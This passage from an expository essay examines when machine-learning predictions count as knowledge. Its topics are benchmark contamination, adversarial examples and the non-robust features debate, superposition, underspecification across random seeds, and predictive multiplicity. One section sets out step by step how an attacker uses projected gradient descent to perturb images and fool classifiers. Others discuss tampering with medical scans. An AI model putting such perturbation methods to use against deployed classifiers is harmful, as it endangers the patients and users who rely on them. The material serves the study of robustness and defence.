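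The label would be useful, but it can't settle how good a result is as evidence. A human doctor's diagnosis isn't an observation either, and it can still be good evidence. Laundering produces a Gettier case only when the diagnosis is true by luck and the agent has some justification for relying on it. Romanchuk and Bondar describe how a guess comes to look justified, which happens just as easily when the guess is false. Memorization makes this worse because if an agent and its "expert" tool have both memorized the same wrong answer key, the tool will confirm the agent's mistake.

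### The reader of the benchmark

The teacher who marks the exam is deceived, because she takes the memorized answer 42 as a sign that the pupil can multiply. Someone who takes a contaminated benchmark score as a sign of a model's ability is deceived in the same way. The pupil and the model need not be deceived about anything, so the comparison holds whether or not models have beliefs.

When a model has memorized test answers, a reader who trusts its score often ends up with a false belief. If memorized answers lift the score from 82% to 90%, she is wrong to conclude that the model can solve 90% of such problems. This isn't a Gettier case, because a Gettier case requires a true belief. Suppose instead that the model recited every answer on the old test, and she concludes that it can solve most problems of this kind. If it can, she is right, but the score didn't depend on that ability. Like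 Smith, she relied on a false premise, that the model worked out the answers.

With partial contamination, the false premise may be harmless. If the model recited 44% of the answers and solved most of the others, the questions it solved are still good evidence that it can solve most such problems. The false premise may also be harmless when ranking models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its method on 74 models that had received known kinds of contaminated training, then examined 47 publicly released ones. Among the public models, contamination raised scores fairly uniformly and rarely changed the order, so a reader may know that one model is better than another even though both scores are too high.

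SWE-bench Verified may have been a worse case. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. Someone who inferred from the gains that the newer models were better programmers may well have been right, but would have relied partly on bad evidence. OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the rise came from this exposure, so we can't say how strongly the rise supports that inference.

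A reader who trusts an uncontaminated score may still be right only by luck. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, and argues that because contamination can rarely be ruled out, a high score is weaker evidence of ability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) distinguishes a score from the confidence it warrants as a sign of general ability, and notes that a higher score doesn't necessarily warrant more. A reader who happens to pick an uncontaminated score from a list of mostly contaminated ones resembles Henry. Once she learns that the others are contaminated, she also loses her justification for taking this one at face value, and would need results on questions the model couldn't have seen.

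## Predictive features that people cannot see

Once someone points out the grass behind a cow, anyone can see that the grass isn't what makes the animal a cow. Networks can also rely on patterns that people can't see even when they know the patterns are there. Such a pattern isn't necessarily a wrong reason. Bees find nectar with the help of ultraviolet markings on petals, which people can't see either, and they don't land on the right flower by luck.

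### How a small change fools a classifier

Much of the evidence about invisible patterns comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) describes a famous case from 2014 in which a classifier labeled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% probability. To people, the altered photograph still looked like the original.

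An attacker finds such a change much as one trains a network, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights. She calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the label she wants, alters the picture slightly in the direction that raises that probability most, scales the total change back if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats. This method is called *projected gradient descent*. The usual defence, *adversarial training*, applies this attack to each training picture and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly.

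The limit on how much a picture may be changed can be very strict. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 color values between 0 and 1. A common limit on the square root of the summed squared changes to these values is 0.5. Spread evenly, that changes each value by less than 0.01.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Earlier researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label.

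Their definitions assume two possible labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns a picture $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted changes, so that for some $\gamma>0$

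$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful, but the attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

An invented example shows why a classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose two measurements distinguish dogs (+1) from cats (−1). The first, ear shape, averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, a faint texture, averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed, a classifier using ear shape alone correctly identifies 84% of the animals, and one using the texture alone identifies 98%. If an attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.2, the ear-shape classifier still identifies 79%, but the texture classifier identifies only 2%. After scaling, the usefulness of ear shape falls from 0.71 to 0.57,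 while that of the texture falls from 0.89 to −0.89.

A training program that only lowers the average error will give the texture more weight, because the texture predicts the labels of unaltered pictures better. Ilyas and colleagues note that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. People also choose which changes to a picture are permitted, usually ones they would overlook. The term "non-robust" therefore describes a feature partly in terms of human eyesight, and can't by itself establish that the feature is a bad reason for the classifier's answer.

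### A training set without the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues first tested whether removing non-robust features from the training pictures would make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. They couldn't list the features, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they altered another, randomly chosen picture until the filter network's last internal layer produced almost the same output for it as for the original. They then gave the altered picture the original's label. Features that the filter network didn't use came from the randomly chosen picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

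The researchers trained a new network on these pictures without any attacks and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test pictures without an attack and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
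| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on how networks learn. But the new network still lacked much of the filter network's robustness. Under the same attack, it scored 62% on unseen pictures that had gone through the filter, so part of the shortfall came from the difference between filtered and ordinary pictures.

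### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The second experiment instead made the fragile features the only useful ones. The researchers altered each training picture, within the limit of 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. They chose the wrong label at random in one version of the training set, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer". Nearly every picture in the new training set looks mislabeled to a person.

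The researchers trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They also used a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, simplified to nine groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

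A network that learned from the visible animals in the last row's training set would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class in the list only 16.2% of the time. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, a network trained on the resulting images gave the next class 65.5% of the time and the correct label 5.8% of the time.

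The small changes that fool an ordinary network contain information that a second network can use to learn to classify ordinary photographs. The patterns also work on new pictures, so they are not accidents of one sample. The networks trained on wrong labels still scored 55% and 44% on a later, separately collected CIFAR-10 test set.

The experiment doesn't show what the patterns are. A fine texture in a deer's coat would produce this result, but so would a trace of how photographers usually photograph deer, if the test pictures also contained it. The experiment also doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and the researchers acknowledged in a footnote that some might not.

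### Replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies from its authors. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether visible features could explain part of the second experiment. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. But the attack shifts the feature slightly towards each image's label, and a network could learn from the resulting weak correlation.

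Goh trained a simple linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With the random labels, it scored 23.5%, where guessing would score 10%. The paper's own CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3% (Goh cites 88%, which is its ImageNet figure), so leakage explains at least a quarter of the improvement over guessing. When the label was the next class instead, Goh's classifier scored only 6.8%. In that version, the attack can reduce a cat's value on a feature from 1 to 0.9, but the feature still indicates "cat" while the image has a different label, which makes this version the better evidence.

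*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63% accuracy and had it label the training pictures. He then trained a second network on only the 18,768 pictures the first had labeled wrongly, with those wrong labels, and it scored 49.7% on the correctly labeled test set. Wallace regards the paper's experiment as a special case of copying one network into another, because a network's mistakes reflect what it has learned.

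Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this supports their view, since copying can work only if the first network's features are useful. Their example is a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake would learn to associate green with frogs, which would help it on the test set. The example also shows that a feature can pass this kind of test and still be a shortcut.

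Nakkiran (2019) posed the most serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed attacks that fool one network but not ten similar ones. They fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the wrong-label experiment with his attacks, the resulting network scored 2.8% on the correct labels and 70.8% on the shifted ones. It had learned from the visible objects, because the alterations contained nothing useful.

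Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features. His pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule based on brightness could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when he trained a network until it also fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer for almost every test picture.

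Even with standard attacks, his results showed less reliance on hidden patterns than the paper's did. For one common type of attack, the network trained on shifted labels followed the visible objects 40.4% of the time and the hidden patterns 23.7%. Whether a network follows the objects or the patterns seems to depend on the kind and size of the attack.

Nakkiran considers the paper's definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has such features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes a related problem, a feature that counts as useful and non-robust but contains no hidden information. If we add a fragile but useless number to a measurement of ear shape, the sum may predict the label because of the ears and fail under attack because of the useless number. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows such features but point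 out that their experiment rules them out. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked data would connect the ears with the wrong animal and fail the test.

They also say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples couldn't be bugs, so the debate ended in a good deal of agreement. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) allows for both possibilities and uses the term *adversarial bugs* only for blind spots in a particular set of weights.

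All the networks in these experiments learned by assigning labels, but a network can also learn from unlabeled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), compares robust and non-robust features across different ways of learning and disputes that the non-robust ones are real features of the data. If a pattern helps only networks that learn from labels, that is some evidence that it belongs more to that way of learning than to the animals. The evidence isn't conclusive, because methods that don't use labels might fail to use a pattern that is really there.

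### Features packed into too few dimensions

Some researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. A network represents a picture internally as a list of numbers, and a list of 512 numbers has room for 512 features that don't interfere with one another. Networks commonly fit more features than that into the same list by letting them overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) mentions ResNet-18, an image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers.

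If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the vector $v_i$, of length 1, is its direction in the list, then the network's reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

This sum is called interference. Suppose, for illustration, that every overlap $v_i\cdot v_j$ is 0.1 and that the network ignores readings below 0.5. An ordinary picture with three other features at full strength produces a false reading of 0.3 for feature $j$, which the network ignores. An attacker who activates 100 other features at a strength of 0.1 each produces a false reading of 1.0, the same as if feature $j$ were fully present.

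Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Making the networks harder to attack through adversarial training also reduced the packing. One exception was an arrangement of features in opposite pairs, which made the networks less vulnerable.

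The evidence from a real classifier is weaker. Nobody can yet count the features in ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately a second network could reconstruct its internal states using a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the superposition in ResNet-18 directly, so they couldn't test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

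Their account may be compatible with the idea of non-robust features. They suggest that attacks combine pieces of useful machinery, which would explain why networks can learn from the wrongly labeled pictures. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts more directly by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. The dropped features also caused more interference on average than those the network kept. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

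The explanations have different consequences for ordinary correct answers. If a network relies on a fragile pattern, that pattern also helps it correctly identify an unaltered deer. But if the vulnerability comes only from interference, the network may have identified the deer by its shape, and the weakness that the attack exploits played no part in the answer. So even if an altered picture can fool a network, the network may have been right about the original for the right reason.

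### Artefacts and strange errors

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some of the hidden patterns may be artefacts comparable to Doppler shifts or lens flares, which mislead people until they understand them and then become useful sources of information. The pitch of an ambulance siren drops as the ambulance passes. A listener may wrongly think the siren itself has changed, but one who understands the effect can use it to work out how fast the ambulance is moving. A lens flare in a photograph may look like a glowing object in the sky, but it is light scattered inside the lens, and an informed viewer can use it to work out where the sun was.

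On this view, a pattern can come partly from the network's own processing and still carry information about the animal. People lack a theory of when such patterns are informative. Superposition might be part of that theory, because it explains how a network could register a feature that isn't in the picture.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs take up Buckner's call for a theory of artefacts because of what they call *strange errors*. These are errors that people would find wildly wrong, caused by changes that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant. An attacker isn't necessary, since some unaltered photographs also produce them. In an example they take from Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks one such mistake would undermine our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about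 cubes are justified.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that to measure justification, we need to know what the errors are like as well as how many there are. If an oncologist is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and a model about 990, a reliabilist who looked only at these figures would say that the model's verdict is better justified. We can judge a doctor without asking what the errors are like, because we make the same kinds of mistakes ourselves and roughly know what to expect.

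This is a good reason for caution in using the model, since a mistake nobody can anticipate is hard to guard against, but it is a weaker reason to think the model's correct answers are lucky. Roger's mistake matters because it suggests that he may not be responding to the shape of the cubes. If we found that he recognized cubes by their shape and had a brief seizure once a year, we would stop doubting his other answers.

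Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose answers never differ from the truth by more than some limit, measured on a scale based on what people find similar. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing could prove that a model meets this condition. The condition might also lead people to reject an accurate model with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one with familiar errors. The scale would also again make human habits the standard.

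### Is there a stable cause?

One standard that doesn't depend on human habits is whether the feature has a stable causal link to the target. The target might produce the feature, as a deer's coat produces a texture in a photograph, or the two might share a cause. Low air pressure, for example, causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so a sailor who reads the barometer can know that a storm is coming. A link is stable if it persists through the changes in surroundings that occur where people use the model.

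The background rule fails this test. It has a cause behind it, since farmers keep cows on grass because cows eat it, but the link disappears when a cow walks onto a beach. Ultraviolet markings pass because the plant produces them wherever it grows. Whether a feature is a good reason depends on what someone infers from it. For example, a Doppler shift passes as a sign of speed but not as a sign that the siren has changed, and a lens flare passes as a sign of the sun but not of a glowing object.

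The source of the patterns in the wrong-label experiment is still unknown. If they come from the animals' coats, a network that uses them is right for a good reason that people happen not to see. If they come from the photographers' habits, its answers have the same fault as answers based on grass. The results on the separately collected test set suggest that the patterns are somewhat stable, but both sets show the same ten classes, and their photographers could share many habits. A better test would be to photograph different animals with the same camera in the same place, and then the same animals with many cameras. Nakkiran's specially constructed alterations would fail this test, since they have no link with the target even in the original collection.

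In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could recognize patients' recorded race from X-rays, which human experts can't do. A patient's bones don't determine which race is correct to record, so the link between the X-ray and the record must be indirect, and high accuracy alone doesn't show what it is. If the networks rely on physical differences between groups of patients, the link might be fairly stable within one country but weaker in another that classifies people differently. If they instead detect differences in equipment between the hospitals that different groups attend, the link would be as fragile as the one between the metal token and the hospital in the pneumonia scans.

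A network meant to detect a disease could use the same signal as a shortcut, to estimate how common the disease is in the patient's group. Its prediction would then be based on statistics about other people, as in the Blue Bus case, even if it always identified recorded race correctly.

One weakness of this standard is that stability is a matter of degree, and someone still has to decide which changes of surroundings count, much as a reliabilist has to decide which situations count. Its advantage is that people can investigate what causes a pattern. A team that discovers how the pattern arises can predict where it will fail, even in settings where the team has not tested the model.

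### Attackers and knowledge

A feature can have a stable cause and still be easy to fake. The temperature of a room causes the reading on its thermometer, but anyone can raise the reading by holding a match to the bulb. People don't conclude from this that thermometers never give knowledge. This fits Vandenburgh's view that a model only needs to withstand the changes expected in use, not every possible attack.

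On this view, a correct diagnosis from an unaltered X-ray may count as knowledge in a clinic where nobody has a reason or an opportunity to tamper with the images, even if changing each pixel by 1% would reverse it. The diagnosis would be less secure if someone could profit from altering the images. Rathkopf and Heinrichs cite Finlayson and colleagues, who argue that medical models are increasingly open to attack because medical data are scattered across separate systems and hospitals struggle to update their equipment. If altered images become common in a hospital, a doctor who happens to receive a genuine one is in Henry's position, however good the basis for the model's diagnosis.

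## Luck in which solution training selects

A network could learn to recognize deer in the same photographs by shape, background or a texture that people can't see. Which of these rules it learns can depend on chance. Before training, a program fills the weights with random numbers, and during training it shuffles the examples. A number called the *random seed* determines both. If a developer runs the same code on the same data with a different seed, she gets a different network, which may do equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data.

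### A hundred BERTs

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on the MNLI inference dataset a hundred times. Every run started from the same pretrained copy of BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

On ordinary held-out MNLI examples, the hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All hundred got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

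The researchers then used HANS, whose sentence pairs expose models that judge entailment by word overlap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four kinds of sentence pair in which the first sentence does not entail the second.

| Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
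| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Accuracy on the first kind, which swaps subject and object, ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best model had only partly learned to tell who did what to whom. Every model failed on the passive sentences in the last row. The seed therefore strongly affected some behaviors but barely changed others.

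### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that training has many equally attractive stopping points. The *loss surface* is like a landscape where each point is a possible setting of the network's weights and the height is the network's error. Training moves downhill on this surface. Two networks with equally low error may lie in the same valley or in valleys separated by a ridge.

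Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such ridges between the hundred BERTs. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks, then

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

is a blend of them, and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moves in a straight line from B to A. The researchers measured the error of the blends on ordinary MNLI examples. Between two of the models that did best on the overlap sentences, the error stayed low all the way. It also stayed low between two of the worst. Between a good model and a bad one, it rose in the middle.

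The models fell into two clusters. Those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but this led some of them to follow the mistaken rule that a sentence entails any complete clause it contains. Models that avoided this mistake tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster, so neither cluster held the intended solution. More training doesn't seem to help. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on.

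Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference inside the networks by joining the early layers of one BERT to the later layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one did little harm at an early layer, but lowered accuracy on MNLI in the last quarter of the network. The models apparently built similar features first, then used them differently.

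Both teams detected the difference with ordinary MNLI examples alone. A developer could therefore use such examples to discover that two of her networks had learned different solutions, but she would still need a special test like HANS to find out which solution was better.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with cases where the data favour the wrong rule. If a background rule labels 95% of the cows and camels correctly and a shape rule labels 93% correctly, training for accuracy favours the background rule, whatever the random seed. If both rules scored 95%, the data would give no reason to prefer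 either, and the seed could determine which one training selects.

One medical example from D'Amour and colleagues is a network that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will suffer acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test, which they usually order in the morning as part of a routine panel. They order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them, so the time of a test is a clue to what the staff already suspect. The researchers trained 15 versions of the network, with five seeds for each of three designs, and all scored about the same on the usual evaluation.

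They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more. Two networks differed only in their seed, but one's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and most of the decisions that flipped did so in only one of the two. Kidney function varies over the day, so the edits removed some medical information as well as clues about the staff. But the comparison shows that the data didn't determine how heavily a network should rely on either. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the times did just as well on ordinary data.

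In the main language example, the task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The researchers trained BERT from scratch with five seeds, then trained each copy further on the task with 20 seeds. The hundred resulting models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To look for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some models but 0.7 in others. More accurate models had only slightly stronger stereotypes, so a model didn't need strong ones to do well.

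### Predictive multiplicity

Models can also disagree about individual cases in the data they were built for. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this *predictive multiplicity* and defines two measures of it. Let $h_0$ be the model a developer plans to use, $\hat R(h)$ the error rate of model $h$ on $n$ cases, and $\mathcal H$ the set of models she could have chosen. The set of competing models, $S_\epsilon(h_0)$, contains the models in $\mathcal H$ whose error rate exceeds that of $h_0$ by at most $\epsilon$.

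*Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with $h_0$:

$$\alpha_\epsilon(h_0)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{h\in S_\epsilon(h_0)}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

*Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that would change if she replaced $h_0$ with a single competing model:

$$\delta_\epsilon(h_0)=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon(h_0)}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

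The symbol $\mathbb 1[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In this invented example, three models diagnose ten patients, and each gets eight right. Model A is the one in use.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Model A | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | − |
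| Model B | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Model C | + | + | + | − | − | + | − | + | − | − |

Model B disagrees with A about patients 1 to 4, and model C disagrees with A about patients 1 and 5. Replacing A with B would change four of the ten diagnoses, so the discrepancy is 40%. Five patients would get a different diagnosis from at least one competing model, so the ambiguity is 50%. Model A is right about patients 3, 4 and 5, but patients 3 and 4 would have had a wrong diagnosis if the developer had picked B, and patient 5 would have had one if the developer had picked C.

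When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The discrepancy therefore can't exceed their combined error rates, $2\hat R(h_0)+\epsilon$. In the table, this limit is 40%, which A and B reach. If a model is wrong on 1% of cases, an equally accurate one can disagree with it on at most 2% of them.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for a dataset of criminal defendants compiled by the news organization ProPublica, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of the people a different prediction. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched all classifiers of a simple type for the greatest conflict. Changing a seed would usually change fewer predictions. Predictive multiplicity also has a version for risk estimates, and *Predictive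 Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a developer withheld every contested prediction, the ambiguity would be the share withheld.

But competing models can agree and still be wrong. The hundred BERTs agreed almost completely about passive sentences because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

### How much of the variation is noise

Two seeds may also differ in accuracy because of which examples happen to be in the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10's small photographs 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. He split the 10,000 test photographs into halves and found that the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only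 0.02 points. Rerunning training until a network scored well would therefore have improved accuracy on new photographs by almost nothing.

The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points on this test set. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar photographs it would be about 0.03 points. For yes-or-no tasks, he derives a formula for the variance that a finite test produces. If the networks have an average error rate $e$ and the test has $n$ questions, the variance of their scores is about

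$$\frac{e}{2n}.$$

With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The best and worst of a hundred equally good networks would then typically differ by about 3.5 points. The formula assumes that when, say, 30% of the networks answer "yes" to a group of questions, "yes" is correct for about 30% of that group, which earlier work found to be roughly true.

Jordan's networks were equally accurate, but they labeled different photographs correctly. Of the networks, 36.2% correctly labeled one test photograph and 60.7% another. The share that labeled both correctly was 21.8%, very close to the 22.0% expected if the two successes were independent. So luck in training hardly changed a network's overall accuracy, but it often determined whether the network labeled a particular photograph correctly. Someone whose network labeled the second photograph correctly would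 have got a wrong label from about two in five of the others.

The models' scores on HANS vary too much for noise to explain. HANS has 1,000 pairs for each kind of sentence. If every model had an independent 19% chance of getting each swapped pair right, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the actual figure was 17.

Jordan found two exceptions to his result, unstable training and distribution shift. Training was unstable, for example, with a larger version of BERT on a small dataset, where he estimated the true standard deviation at about 2 points. To measure the effect of distribution shift, he used a thousand networks trained on ImageNet. Their estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. He says nobody knows why shifted data have this effect. Underspecification would produce it, since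 the training data constrain a network's behaviour on photographs much more than on drawings.

### Seeds in newer language models

Results for text-generating models are also mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds to each of five models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs trained in much the same way, but a few were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. The probabilities were also more alike for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rarer words and those that carry most of the content.

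Two studies tested whether a language model learns better if it first trains briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), this raised a 3-billion-weight model's average score on a range of tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in several languages, the same set-up helped in some runs and hurt in others. A model's average score can therefore be stable across seeds while a particular skill varies, as with the hundred BERTs. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which cost too much to train repeatedly just to compare seeds.

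### Luck in having an ability

A mother carries the gene for red-green colour blindness, so each of her sons has a 50% chance of inheriting it. One son is colour-blind and the other isn't. The second son looks at a strawberry and sees that it is red. He could easily have been colour-blind, but he still knows that the strawberry is red.

Philosophers usually treat this kind of luck as harmless to knowledge, like the evidential luck of someone who happens to overhear a conversation. The son is lucky to have the eyesight, but once he has it, he isn't lucky to be right.

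The same may be true of a network. Suppose a training procedure produces a network that recognizes cows by their shape for one random seed in ten, and by the grass for the other nine (these numbers are invented). All the networks score 95% on the usual test. A developer trains one network, and it happens to use shape. When shown a cow on a beach, it answers "cow". On this view, chance gave the network the ability that produced the correct answer.

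### The network or the recipe

That verdict assumes that the method behind the answer is *this trained network*. On that assumption, we test for safety by keeping the weights fixed and varying the picture. The network would also be right about other cows on beaches and camels on grass, so its answer is safe.

If the method is instead *this training recipe*, meaning the code and data with whatever seed comes up, the other seeds count as nearby possibilities. Nine in ten of them give a network that would have missed the cow on the beach, so the same answer is now unsafe. Nearly every seed gives a network that recognizes a cow on grass, so that answer is safe if we consider only this picture. But if we judge the recipe by all the answers it would give nearby, its failures on beaches make this answer unsafe too.

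Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of it in 1998. Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, but every such process fits many descriptions. A man who sees a maple tree through a window is using his eyes, using his eyes in poor light, and looking at a tree on a Tuesday. These processes may have different success rates. If the description is narrow enough to fit only this one belief, the rate is either 0% or 100%, so every true belief counts as justified.

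For the hundred BERTs, the success rate can depend heavily on whether we assess a single network or the recipe that produced it. On sentences with subject and object swapped, the best network's success rate is 66%, while the recipe's is 19%. On ordinary MNLI examples, both rates are about 84%. The choice between network and recipe therefore matters most where training is underspecified.

One way to choose between treating the network and treating the training recipe as the method is to ask what happened when the belief was formed. The network's weights were fixed before anyone showed it the cow on the beach, just as the son's eyes had developed before he saw the strawberry. This favours treating the network as the method. But if a company retrains its classifier every night with a new random seed, the answer a customer gets depends on that night's seed. She is more like someone whose colour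 vision comes and goes at random from day to day, so in her case it seems better to treat the recipe as the method.

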